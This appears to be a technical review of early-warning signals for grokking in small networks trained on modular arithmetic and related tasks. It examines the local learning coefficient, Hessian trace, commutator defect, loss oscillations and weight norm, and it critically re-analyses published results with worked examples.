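Cullen and colleagues model memorization as a stage in which the neurons' incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights change. Each candidate answer then has its own linear fit to the same squared features. If r of these features are independent, each answer contributes r directions in which the loss is quadratic, and each direction adds 1/2 to the LLC. With p answers, the LLC is pr/2.

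They bound r between 2p − 1 and K. For this network, r equals K. Combinations of squared sums can single out any entry of the addition table, so each random neuron adds an independent feature until there are 2,809 features, and this network has only 1,024 neurons.

For the generalizing solution, Cullen and colleagues count all the weights. Each neuron has 106 incoming weights and 53 outgoing ones, 159 in total. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so one direction per neuron has no effect on the loss. That leaves 158, or 3p − 1, directions per neuron. They call this value generic because they assume that the neurons have no special relations to one another.

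| Solution | Formula | Value for p = 53, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | about 2,783 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalizing, generic | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

Taken literally, these values predict a rise rather than the observed fall, because the generic value for the generalizing solution is almost three times the upper bound for memorization.

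One reason is that the two formulas count different weights. The memorizing value is calculated with the incoming weights fixed, so it leaves them out, while the generalizing value includes them. The SGLD sampler moves all the weights at every checkpoint, so a fair comparison would need the LLC of a memorizing solution with none of them fixed.

The generic formula also overcounts on this task because it treats the input as an arbitrary list of 106 numbers, but the network only receives pairs. The whole table has 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 outputs, so weight changes can alter them in at most that many independent ways. Half of this number is about 74,400, which is less than 80,896. For the training pairs, which the sampler uses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 29,800. That is still above 27,136, so the correction alone doesn't produce a fall either.

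### Fewer effective neurons

Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may amount to fewer distinct neurons than it has. For example, two neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other can be replaced by one, and a neuron with no outgoing weights contributes nothing. If only K_eff distinct neurons remain, and these are otherwise generic, the LLC is

λ = K_eff (3p − 1)/2

or 79 for each effective neuron when p = 53. The result is below 27,136 if K_eff is at most 343, about a third of the 1,024 neurons. Getting below the lower bound for memorization would take 35 or fewer.

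This could restore the predicted fall, but Cullen and colleagues offer it only as a qualification to their formula. In their appendices, they prove the general results and describe the sampler settings, but they don't count the effective neurons in the trained networks. Anyone with the checkpoints could count them at the peak and at the end by dropping neurons with negligible weights and merging those with proportional incoming weights.

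The LLC could also fall with all 1,024 neurons in use. Cullen and colleagues point out that special algebraic relations between neurons can reduce the number of independent directions. Neurons tuned to a single frequency plausibly have such relations. The incoming weights of all neurons with the same frequency are combinations of the same four waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the two inputs. Weight changes in different neurons can then have the same effect on the outputs, and that effect contributes to the LLC only once.

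### What the scaling test confirms

Cullen and colleagues tested how the LLC of trained networks depends on the modulus p and the width K. It grew linearly with p at fixed K and with K at fixed p, as the generic formula predicts. The growth with K is evidence that the effective number of neurons doesn't stay constant as networks get wider. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a small one with redundant neurons added.

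The memorizing value pK/2 also grows linearly with both p and K, however, so the test can't distinguish the two formulas. It also doesn't show whether a network uses all its neurons or a fixed share of them. A network that always used a quarter of its neurons would pass too, although its LLC would be below the memorizing value.

The absolute size of the estimates is too unreliable to separate these cases. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on the same trained model, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed and interpreted the values only up to an unknown scale.

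Part of the cause is that the pull makes the estimator undercount shallow directions. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the estimate for a loss of 0.01w² is about 0.05 instead of 0.5. This estimate is nearly inversely proportional to the strength of the pull. If a network has many such directions, a change in the estimate can reflect a change in curvature rather than in the exponent that defines the LLC.

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) found that the LLC grew little with network width. Its networks used a learned embedding and a different activation function, and the two teams also used different sampling settings. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

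### Which solution the theory prefers, and when training reaches it

The paper makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the generalizing solution is statistically preferred, which in singular learning theory means it has the lower LLC at equal training loss. The measured fall in LLC supports this claim. The generic formulas give the generalizing solution the higher LLC, so they support the claim only when combined with an assumption about effective neurons or special relations, which nobody has checked in these networks.

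The theory's assumptions also fit the task poorly. Panickssery and Vaintrob point out that Watanabe's results assume few possible answers and unlimited examples, whereas modular addition has p answers and at most p² examples. In this experiment, the memorizing upper bound of 27,136 is about 24 times the number of training pairs.

When networks have different architectures, the one with the lower LLC isn't always the one that generalizes. In a footnote, Lakkapragada compares a wide ReLU network that memorized a wave-fitting task with a simple Fourier model that generalized. The memorizing network had the lower LLC because so many of its weight settings were equivalent.

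The second claim is about when training moves from one solution to the other. The formulas don't include time, so they can't show when this happens. Cullen and colleagues instead rely on the measured curves, and they acknowledge that a full theoretical link between Bayesian preference and gradient descent is still missing.

The paper examines how the learning rate affects the delay. It measures the delay's severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. For example, a run scores 0.3 if it memorizes the training data immediately and its validation accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% three tenths of the way through. Both the severity and the peak LLC were lower at higher learning rates.

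Cullen and colleagues call the connection interpretive. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further in each epoch, which could shorten the delay regardless of the LLC. The measure also scores any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy as zero, so a network that never generalizes gets the same score as one with no delay.

### LLC curves in other grokking runs

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) includes an LLC curve for another small network without attention, trained on addition modulo 53. The LLC rose at first, then declined smoothly. The paper also tracked an effective number of features in the network's activity, estimated with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features). This number dropped sharply when the network generalized, around epoch 60. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91, but this is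 weak evidence that they changed at the same time, because two curves that both fall over a run will usually be correlated. The LLC's smooth decline also gives a detector no clear moment to fire.

Lakkapragada's 500 networks were not transformers either, and the LLC estimates from before and after grokking don't form a curve.

At least one LLC curve exists for a transformer that grokked. It comes from a course project that trained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 113 together. The project varied the share of addition problems in the training data from 30% to 70%, and the network generalized on the two operations at different times. The LLC rose quickly as the network overfitted and then fell as it generalized, much as in the squared-activation networks. When one operation dominated the data, the LLC began to fall earlier and the network generalized sooner on that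 operation.

But the curve declined only once, not once for each operation. A detector based on it would have reported a single transition where the test losses showed two. Frequent spikes in the training loss made these curves rough, and the roughness may have hidden a second, smaller decline.

In *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also apply singular learning theory to grokking transformers, including one with 48 layers. They analyze the learning coefficient in a simpler stand-in model built to allow exact calculation, rather than estimating it in the transformers.

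### The missing comparison with restricted loss

Cullen and colleagues compared the timing of their LLC curve with validation accuracy, not with the formation of a Fourier circuit. The fall in the LLC could therefore reflect the growth of the general solution, the removal of memorized answers, or both. Restricted and excluded loss could help distinguish these possibilities, but no published run appears to include either measure alongside an LLC curve.

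A few studies come close:

- Panickssery and Vaintrob plotted the test loss at several checkpoints after removing all but one frequency from the embedding, which is similar to restricted loss. They plotted the LLC separately and didn't compare the timing.
- Mehendale and Chopra trained networks with squared activations, like those of Cullen and colleagues, as well as the 29 transformers that grokked. They tracked rank, sparsity and norms, but not the LLC.
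- *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) plots restricted and excluded accuracy for a transformer trained on addition modulo 197. The paper also tracks local intrinsic dimension, which describes the shape of the network's representations, not the volume of good weights.

The public checkpoints of the original transformer and its reproductions would be enough for a first comparison. If the LLC peaked around the time restricted loss starts to fall, that would link the peak to circuit formation. If the LLC instead kept rising until excluded loss was climbing steeply, its later fall would fit the removal of memorization better.

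With the chain lengths Cullen and colleagues used, each checkpoint needs 2,100 sampling steps, so 400 checkpoints need 840,000 steps, 21 times the 40,000 in the original training run. At the speed 575-lab reported for its training run, that would take roughly seven hours on one data-centre graphics card. The sampler would need retuning first, because these transformers use a different loss and much stronger weight decay.

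## Curvature: the Hessian trace and the order of gradient steps

The LLC doesn't depend on how steeply the loss rises around a solution, so it is 1/2 for both w² and 100w². Curvature measures that steepness, and estimating it doesn't take a long sampling run. Researchers have tracked it during grokking with the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature over all the weights, and the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order.

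### Estimating the trace from random vectors

The curvature along one weight is the second derivative of the loss, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves. A loss of w² has curvature 2, and a loss of 100w² has curvature 200. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives. Its diagonal holds the curvature along each weight, and each other entry is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. The trace is the sum of the diagonal. The network of Cullen and colleagues has 162,816 weights, so its full Hessian would have about 26.5 billion entries.

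The Hutchinson method estimates the trace without building the table.

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry for each weight, either +1 or −1.
2. Compute the gradient g, multiply it by v to get the single number g · v, and differentiate that number. The result is Hv.
3. Multiply by v again to get vᵀHv.
4. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.

Each diagonal entry is multiplied by (+1)² or (−1)², which both equal 1, so its value never changes. The off-diagonal entries get random signs and cancel on average. For example, if a Hessian has 2 and 4 on the diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal places, the vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 4. Their average is 6, which is the trace. Cullen and colleagues averaged over 100 random vectors.

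Positive and negative curvature can also cancel in the trace. For example, the surface x² − y² curves upwards in one direction and downwards in the other, so its Hessian has a trace of zero at the centre. The trace is therefore easiest to interpret near a minimum, where no direction curves downwards.

### The trace and the LLC in the same runs

In the 100-seed runs, the average trace closely followed the average LLC until the network had generalized. Both peaked before validation accuracy rose, and both fell afterwards. Once accuracy had saturated, the trace began to rise while the LLC kept falling.

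Cullen and colleagues attribute this split to the late simplification that they think also lowers the LLC. In their interpretation, the loss meanwhile becomes steeper in the directions that still affect the output, which raises the trace. They conclude that the trace is a useful proxy for complexity during the transition but not a complete measure of it.

The earlier agreement between the curves is partly built into the LLC estimator. Once the sampler has settled, a direction with curvature h adds

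½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate, where γ is the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. For shallow directions, this is nearly proportional to h, so together they add an amount proportional to their share of the trace. A very steep direction adds 1/2, however steep it becomes.

The same formula can make the trace rise while the LLC estimate falls. With nβ = 30 and γ = 5, 100 directions of curvature 0.1 have a trace of 10 and an LLC estimate of about 19. If 10 directions of curvature 2 replace them, the trace doubles to 20 and the estimate falls to about 5. This example illustrates the paper's interpretation. Comparing the individual curvatures at the peak and at the end of training would show whether such a change happened.

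The peak in the Hessian trace is as slow to confirm as the peak in the LLC, which is a drawback for an alarm. Because the trace also rises late in training, a detector that fires on rising curvature could fire again after the network has finished generalizing.

### Curvature depends on how the weights are scaled

The curvature of a network's loss can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Suppose a single neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v computes v(wx)² for an input x, and the loss is ½(vw² − 1)². The neuron computes x² both when w = 1 and v = 1 and when w = 2 and v = 1/4, but the Hessian trace is 5 in the first case and 17 in the second. The LLC is 1/2 in both cases.

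ReLU networks have a similar freedom, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used such symmetries to build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. Researchers have proposed corrected measures, but other kinds of rescaling, such as rescaling neurons one at a time, can still change these measures, according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021).

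Training doesn't rescale weights arbitrarily, so a curvature peak within one run can still mark a real change. But weight decay steadily changes the size of the weights, so a difference in trace between two distant checkpoints, or between two networks, can reflect weight size as well as what the network computes.

### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures curvature using only ordinary gradients. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B, and start from the weights θ. A step on A followed by a step on B leads to

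θ_AB = θ − η g_A(θ) − η g_B(θ − η g_A(θ))

where η is the step size and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. Taking the steps in the opposite order leads to θ_BA. The commutator defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ ‖η g_B‖)

with both gradients in the denominator taken at θ. If the loss has no curvature, the gradients are the same everywhere, the order doesn't matter, and D is zero.

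For example, take a single weight w and a step size of 0.1. Batch A has the loss w², so its gradient is 2w. Batch B has the loss w, so its gradient is always 1.

| | Start at w = 1 | Start at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 → 0.8 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.08 → −0.02 |
| B, then A | 1 → 0.9 → 0.72 | 0.1 → 0 → 0 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Product of the two first steps | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
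| Defect | 1 | 10 |

The curvature of w² is 2 at both starting points, yet the defect is ten times larger at the second, where the gradient on A is ten times smaller. For small steps, the difference between the two endpoints is proportional to curvature times gradient. The formula divides this difference by the product of two gradients, so the defect is roughly curvature divided by gradient size. The defect can therefore grow because the network fits its training examples better and its gradients shrink. In a real network, curvature and gradients both change, and a curve of the defect alone doesn't show which caused a rise.

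### The alarm in modular arithmetic

Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on half of the table for arithmetic modulo 97. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, they generalized on four operations: a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b². They did not generalize on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, which served as controls. Each measurement is the median defect over nine pairs of batches, which takes 36 gradient computations. The alarm fires when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements.

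In all 12 runs that generalized (four operations with three seeds each), the alarm fired before test accuracy reached 90%. The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps and averaged 1,117. In one addition run, the alarm came at step 2,000 and the onset at step 3,100. Memorization was over by about step 500, so the alarm doesn't simply mark its end. Xu didn't compare the defect with restricted or excluded loss, so it's unclear whether the alarm fires during circuit formation or cleanup.

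Xu reports a defect 10 to 1,000 times higher in runs that generalized than in the controls. The defect rose to 500 to 2,000 times its own baseline in the runs that generalized and 30 to 50 times in the controls, so the controls also passed the tenfold part of the firing rule. A threshold of 100 times the baseline would separate the two groups, but it would fire later, and the published leads are for the tenfold threshold. Early in training, the curves of the two groups overlap.

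Networks trained without weight decay are a better control because they learn the same operations. Their defect accelerated about as much, but only one of the twelve runs generalized, at step 41,700. Xu therefore describes a rising defect as a sign that the loss landscape is reorganizing, which doesn't predict whether the network will generalize.

### Blocking movement and adding pushes

Xu also intervened in training to test whether curvature plays a causal role. A single direction accounts for 68–83% of the variance in the attention weights' path during training. The difference θ_AB − θ_BA is almost exactly perpendicular to the path's main directions, as expected in a space of 290,000 dimensions, where almost any vector is nearly perpendicular to a few given directions. The main directions still captured about two to three times as much of the difference as random directions did.

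For the first intervention, Xu took 16 main directions from an earlier run and trained new networks. From step 500, Xu multiplied the part of each gradient perpendicular to these directions by 1 − s. At s = 0.75, this delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps, or 20–25%. At s = 1, none of the 12 runs generalized.

With s = 1, the network failed to generalize whether the 16 directions were the main ones or random. This shows only that 16 directions are too few for a network of this size to learn the task. It does not establish Xu's conclusion that movement perpendicular to the main path is necessary for grokking.

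The partial interventions are more informative, since random directions changed the onset by less than 50 steps at intermediate strengths. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the gradient lies outside 16 random directions, so the random version multiplies almost the whole gradient by 1 − s. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels such a factor by dividing its updates by the recent size of the gradient. The random version therefore barely changes training, while the version with the main directions changes the balance between two parts of the gradient. The delay is evidence that this balance matters, but it isn't direct evidence about the defect, because the intervention limits how the weights move and doesn't set the curvature.

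The second intervention pushed the weights along θ_AB − θ_BA every 50 steps, with each push 50 to 500 times the size of a normal gradient step. All 27 runs generalized at around step 3,200, no earlier than without the pushes. Random pushes of the same size also made no difference. This suggests that a high defect is a symptom of the transition and that increasing the defect does not make the transition happen earlier.

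This result may be specific to modular arithmetic. In a follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), a single push reduced the time to generalization from about 2,900 to 1,500 steps on Dyck, a task in which a network tracks how deeply parentheses are nested. On SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the same kind of push prevented generalization within the training budget. With added noise, networks generalized on SCAN at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in untouched runs, a small gain relative to the spread between seeds.

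### Testing the power law

Xu repeated the modular-arithmetic experiment at six learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.01. Across 43 runs, the lead grew in proportion to the onset step raised to the power 1.27, with an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). Because the exponent is above 1, the lead takes up a larger share of the time to onset in slower runs. The share was 24% at a learning rate of 0.003 and 95% at 0.00003. Xu concludes that the warning improves as training slows.

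A detector whose alarm is unrelated to the onset would produce the same pattern. If the alarm always fires at step 500, the lead is 500 steps for an onset at step 1,000, 9,500 for an onset at step 10,000, and 99,500 for an onset at step 100,000. A power law fitted to these three points has an exponent of 1.15 and an R² above 0.99. The lead also grows from 50% to 99.5% of the training steps before the onset.

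In Xu's averages, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00003 moved the onset from about step 2,700 to step 136,000 and increased the lead from 1,117 to about 128,000 steps. The alarm therefore moved from about step 1,600 to step 8,000, five times later, while the onset came 50 times later. These averages give a rough exponent of 1.21. It would have been 1.22 if the alarm had stayed at step 1,600, so the exponent can't show whether the alarm moved.

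The alarm did move. In one much slower setup, with three layers and a weight decay of 0.1, it came at about step 185,000, and the onset came at about step 585,000. But a lower learning rate generally slows memorization too, so an alarm tied to memorization would also come later. Separating the two explanations requires runs with the same settings but different onsets.

The follow-up lists individual runs for SCAN and Dyck, where the lead grew with exponents of 1.18 and 1.13. Here the onset is the first of three consecutive evaluations with at least 98% test accuracy. Replacing every SCAN alarm with one at step 1,000 and refitting the 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, almost the same as the published 1.18 and 0.990. The table shows every learning rate at which all three seeds had an alarm.

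| Task and learning rate | Onsets of the three seeds | Alarms, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.00005 | 14,000; 14,500; 27,000 | 2,000; 1,000; 2,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0001 | 6,500; 7,000; 7,200 | 700; 1,700; 1,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,800; 4,000; 16,000 | 1,000; 1,500; 1,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 29,000; 32,000; 44,000 | 13,500; 9,000; 1,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0005 | 5,800; 6,800; 10,800 | 600; 400; 1,000 |
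| Dyck, 0.001 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 | 200; 200; 200 |
| Dyck, 0.01 | 2,900; 3,700; 11,900 | 300; 200; 900 |

In two of the Dyck rows, the last network to generalize also had the latest alarm. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the order was reversed. At 0.001, all three alarms came at step 200, although the onsets ranged from 2,900 to 7,500. Xu measured the defect no more often than every 100 steps, so step 200 fell within the first three measurements, which make up the baseline. Three seeds per row are too few to rule out a weak link between alarm and onset times, but in most rows the alarm would have poorly predicted when the network would generalize.

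The power-law fit also leaves out many runs. In modular arithmetic, all four operations generalized at all six learning rates, for a total of 72 runs with three seeds per setting, but the fit uses only the 43 with a detectable alarm. At high learning rates, the defect peaked at about 20 to 60, close to the absolute threshold of 20, so some of the missing runs probably never triggered the alarm. Counting all 29 missing runs as misses would give a miss rate of about 40%.

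### Early oscillations in the training loss

An earlier proposal, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), needed only the first few hundred values of the training loss. The researchers wanted to avoid long training runs with settings that would never lead to generalization. They started from other researchers' observation that grokking often accompanies slingshots, in which training alternates between stable and unstable periods.

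They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the energy (sum of squares) of the remaining oscillations. They then compared a map of this energy with a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked similar to them when half the data was used for training, and they proposed using the energy as an early indicator of grokking.

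The proposal involves curvature because gradient descent can overshoot and oscillate along directions of high curvature. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also estimated the largest and smallest curvature across all directions. The largest was high, while the smallest was usually close to zero but became negative during slingshots.

Similar maps are limited evidence because each point has its own learning rate and weight decay. These settings affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalizing, so the energy may add no information beyond the settings themselves. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed would test this. The paper also reports that high learning rates increase oscillations without directly producing grokking. The energy is meant to predict whether a network will generalize, so it doesn't show when the change happens.

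In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) later used loss histories for the narrower purpose of predicting sudden spikes in the training loss of transformers learning modular addition. A simple measure of the loss curve's roughness gave advance warning of all 23 spikes in new runs, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. However, loss spikes can occur without generalization.

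Forecasts of grokking have since improved by combining several signals. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a forecaster predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead in handwritten-digit classifiers trained from new seeds. Its warning time fell sharply when interventions held the weight norm at values where ordinary runs never generalize.

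## Weight norm: a cause of the delay that announces it late

The weight norm takes much less computation to track than curvature. It is usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so computing it requires no data or extra gradients. It also strongly influences how long a network takes to generalize. But when Golwala tested it as an alarm on modular arithmetic, it fired only after test accuracy had risen.

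### Why the norm should fall

Once a network has fitted its training examples, the loss gradient is small, and weight decay can move the network towards the general solution if that solution requires smaller weights. The weight norm should then fall during the transition, as it did in the original run.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea by comparing a memorizing circuit with a generalizing one. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A memorizing circuit has to store something for every training example, so it gets less efficient as the training set grows. The generalizing circuit handles new examples without needing larger weights, so its efficiency stays the same. Experiments with one-layer transformers confirmed both predictions. They also showed that below a critical training-set size, a network that has already generalized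 goes back to memorizing if training continues.

*Omnigrok* (2022) describes the same process in terms of the norm alone. Training loss is high when the norm is below some value w_c and low above it. Test loss is low only near w_c. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples while its norm is far above w_c, and it generalizes later, when weight decay has brought the norm down near w_c. In line with this account, larger starting weights can induce grokking on tasks where it doesn't normally occur.

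Weight shrinkage is at most part of what sets the time to generalization. If it alone set the pace, halving either the learning rate or the weight decay would double that time, because either change halves the shrinkage per step. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured smaller effects in 297 simple layered networks that grokked on modular addition or division. Halving the weight decay multiplied the onset step by about 1.6, and halving the learning rate multiplied it by about 1.4. Doubling the share of the table used for training had a larger effect, dividing the onset step by about four.

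### Two alarms on the same eight runs

Golwala tested the weight norm on the same eight runs of multiplication modulo 97 used to test the running average of the gradient. Each run trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the multiplication table with a weight decay of 1. Golwala adds up the norms of the separate weight matrices instead of taking a single norm over all the weights. The alarm fires when this sum drops below 75% of its value at step 3,000.

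The competing alarm uses the network's internal representations. Each input pair produces a list of numbers just before the output layer, which can be treated as a point in space. All pairs with the same answer form a class, and the average of their points is the centre of the class. The class-distance ratio is

(mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of points from their own centre)

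Suppose one class has points at 0 and 4 on a line and another has points at 3 and 7. The centres are 2 and 5, so the ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. If the first class moves to 1 and 3 and the second to 4 and 6, the centres don't change but the ratio rises to 9. The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

| Seed | Onset (95%) | Ratio alarm | Norm alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 | 4,800 | 5,500 |
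| 1 | 5,400 | 4,400 | 5,700 |
| 2 | 5,900 | 4,600 | 6,800 |
| 3 | 4,700 | 3,900 | 5,200 |
| 42 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,300 |
| 123 | 5,200 | 4,100 | 5,600 |
| 777 | 5,100 | 3,900 | 5,600 |
| 9999 | 4,200 | 3,500 | 4,700 |

The ratio alarm fires 950 ± 250 steps before the onset, and the norm alarm fires 450 ± 200 steps after it. The norm alarm's timing follows the onset rather than a fixed schedule. Across the eight runs, the step at which it fires has a correlation of 0.94 with the onset, against 0.85 for the ratio. The norm alarm also fired 300 to 2,300 steps after the onset in every other modular-arithmetic run for which Golwala reports it. These runs covered other operations, moduli, depths and training shares.

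The ratio's lead is less useful than it looks, because anyone with the labeled held-out data needed to compute the ratio can also compute test accuracy. Golwala used held-out data so that memorization couldn't inflate the ratio. In five further runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the ratio's alarm. Accuracy was 32–37% in three runs, 7% in one and 99% in one. An alarm set at 10% test accuracy would have fired no more than 200 steps after the ratio's in four of the five runs. The ratio is also slow to compute. One evaluation took as long as 41 training steps, while computing the norm took about a tenth of a step.

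Golwala's single-seed comparisons suggest that the ratio's lead grows when generalization is slow. The lead was 2,900 steps for division and 3,400 steps with only 20% of the table. It disappeared with 40% and 50% of the table, which Golwala attributes to representations and accuracy changing almost together. But those two runs can't test that explanation, because their onsets came at steps 3,000 and 3,100 and the baseline is the value at step 3,000, which left no time for an early alarm. Individual leads are also hard to reproduce. With seed 42, the same task had its onset at step 5,000 in the main experiment and at step 6,400 in a later one.

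### What the threshold and the baseline decide

Part of the norm's lag comes from the alarm rule, which requires the norm to fall by 25%. At Golwala's settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, so even with no gradient from the loss, that fall would take 288 steps. If the norm stayed level until the onset and then fell at this rate, the alarm would come 288 steps late. With a 10% threshold, it would come 106 steps late.

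Lowering the threshold can make the detector fire before the onset instead of after it. In a hypothetical run with its onset at step 5,100, the weight norm falls slowly from 100 at step 3,000 to 90 at step 5,000, and then falls by 3 every 100 steps.

| Drop that fires the alarm | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | leads by 1,100 |
| 10% | 5,000 | leads by 100 |
| 25% | 5,500 | lags by 400 |
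| 40% | 6,000 | lags by 900 |

The 5% alarm has a long lead because the slow drift triggers it, and that drift would probably also occur in a network that never generalized. Golwala picked the thresholds in a preliminary sweep on one seed and then kept them fixed, so the published lag applies to a 25% drop in the norm, not to the norm in general.

The baseline matters just as much. Kataria compared the norm at onset with its value at the end of memorization, rather than at a fixed step. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the median ratio was 0.42, and the middle half ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. A 25% drop from the value at the end of memorization would therefore have come before the onset in at least three quarters of these runs. No single percentage marks the onset, because one network may generalize after losing half of its norm and another only after losing two thirds.

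Kataria also found that the norm at memorization did not predict the onset, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Networks whose norm fell faster did generalize sooner, but the 14 runs had different learning rates and weight decays, so the rate may only reflect these settings.

The same rule gives a very different result on another task. Golwala trained a two-layer transformer to combine permutations of five objects, which gives 120 possible answers. The norm alarm fired at step 7,600, which was 12,600 steps before the onset at step 20,200. The ratio fired at step 5,400. This is only one run, but it shows that a 25% drop has no fixed relation to generalization across tasks. Someone who had learned from modular arithmetic to expect the alarm a few hundred steps late would get little help from one that fires 12,600 steps early. In discussing this run, Golwala places the norm signal near step 12,500,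 apparently by reading the lead in the table as a step number.

### Holding the norm at a chosen value

None of these curves shows whether the norm affects generalization or merely falls along with it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by preventing the norm from changing. They mostly used a simple layered network with a learned embedding and 256 hidden neurons, trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59. They define the onset of generalization as the point where test accuracy reaches 90%.

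The network first trained freely. Its weight norm peaked at around step 340, during memorization, and then fell. At the onset of generalization, the norm was about 55, and this value varied by only 1–2% when the share of data used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. That looks like a threshold the norm must cross before the network can generalize.

To test this, they repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. From a fixed step before generalization, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor after every update to return the norm to a set multiple of its value at onset in the unconstrained run. This held the norm constant while still allowing individual weights to change. The table gives the median onset over 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001, and results for a one-layer attention network without layer normalization (a step that rescales the network's internal activity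 to a standard size).

| Held norm, relative to free onset value | Onset, layered network | Onset, attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so 55 is not a threshold. But the norm had a large effect on the time this took. In a finer sweep of the layered network, the median onset followed

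T ∝ e^(αρ), with α = 7.64

where ρ is the held norm divided by the free value at onset. Raising the norm by a tenth of that value roughly doubles the time to generalization. The formula fitted well for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. At 1.30, the delay was about 30% shorter than it predicts. Four moduli from 41 to 71 shared nearly the same exponent, while the attention network's was about twice as large, at 15.5.

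At ρ = 1.30, no seed generalized before step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues had earlier concluded wrongly that a high norm prevents grokking, because their runs lasted only 20,000 steps.

They also ruled out some other explanations. Rescaling the weights after every update caused almost no delay at ρ = 1.00, so the procedure itself does not explain the delay. A single rescaling had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual path. Larger weights also make each update relatively smaller, which could slow learning, but raising the learning rate eightfold brought the onset forward only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the range of norms in the table changed it by a factor of 19.

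Truong and colleagues' claim that no weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm states goes beyond their evidence, because they compared only decays of 1 and above. Their free runs with a decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, which is also the held norm at ρ = 1.15. Comparing the onset times of these two sets of runs would show whether holding the norm has any effect that weaker decay doesn't.

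Layer normalization weakens the effect considerably, because larger weights before the normalization step don't produce larger outputs. With layer normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights constant no more than doubled the delay. The original transformer has no layer normalization, but Golwala used a standard transformer encoder, which normally includes it. Part of the norm in that test may therefore have had little to do with the network's function.

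### The size of the outputs

Scaling up all the weights also scales up the logits. Under cross-entropy, large logits bring the probability of the right answer close to 1 on every training pair, which leaves almost no gradient. The delay could therefore come from large logits rather than large weights.

Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the norm from that of logit size by dividing the logits by a constant temperature before computing the loss. This shrinks the logits that the loss receives without changing the norm. With modulus 59, raising the held norm by 15% moved the median onset from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Keeping the norm there and setting the temperature to 1.7 brought the onset back to step 3,450. Memorization took 175 to 200 steps in all these runs, so the temperature affected the delay and not the general speed of training.

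Restoring the logits to their original size removed 83% of the added delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97, so under cross-entropy the norm acts mostly through the outputs. Under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, the same increase in norm multiplied the time to onset by only 1.7 to 1.9, compared with 3.4 under cross-entropy. Truong leaves open how the norm acts under squared error.

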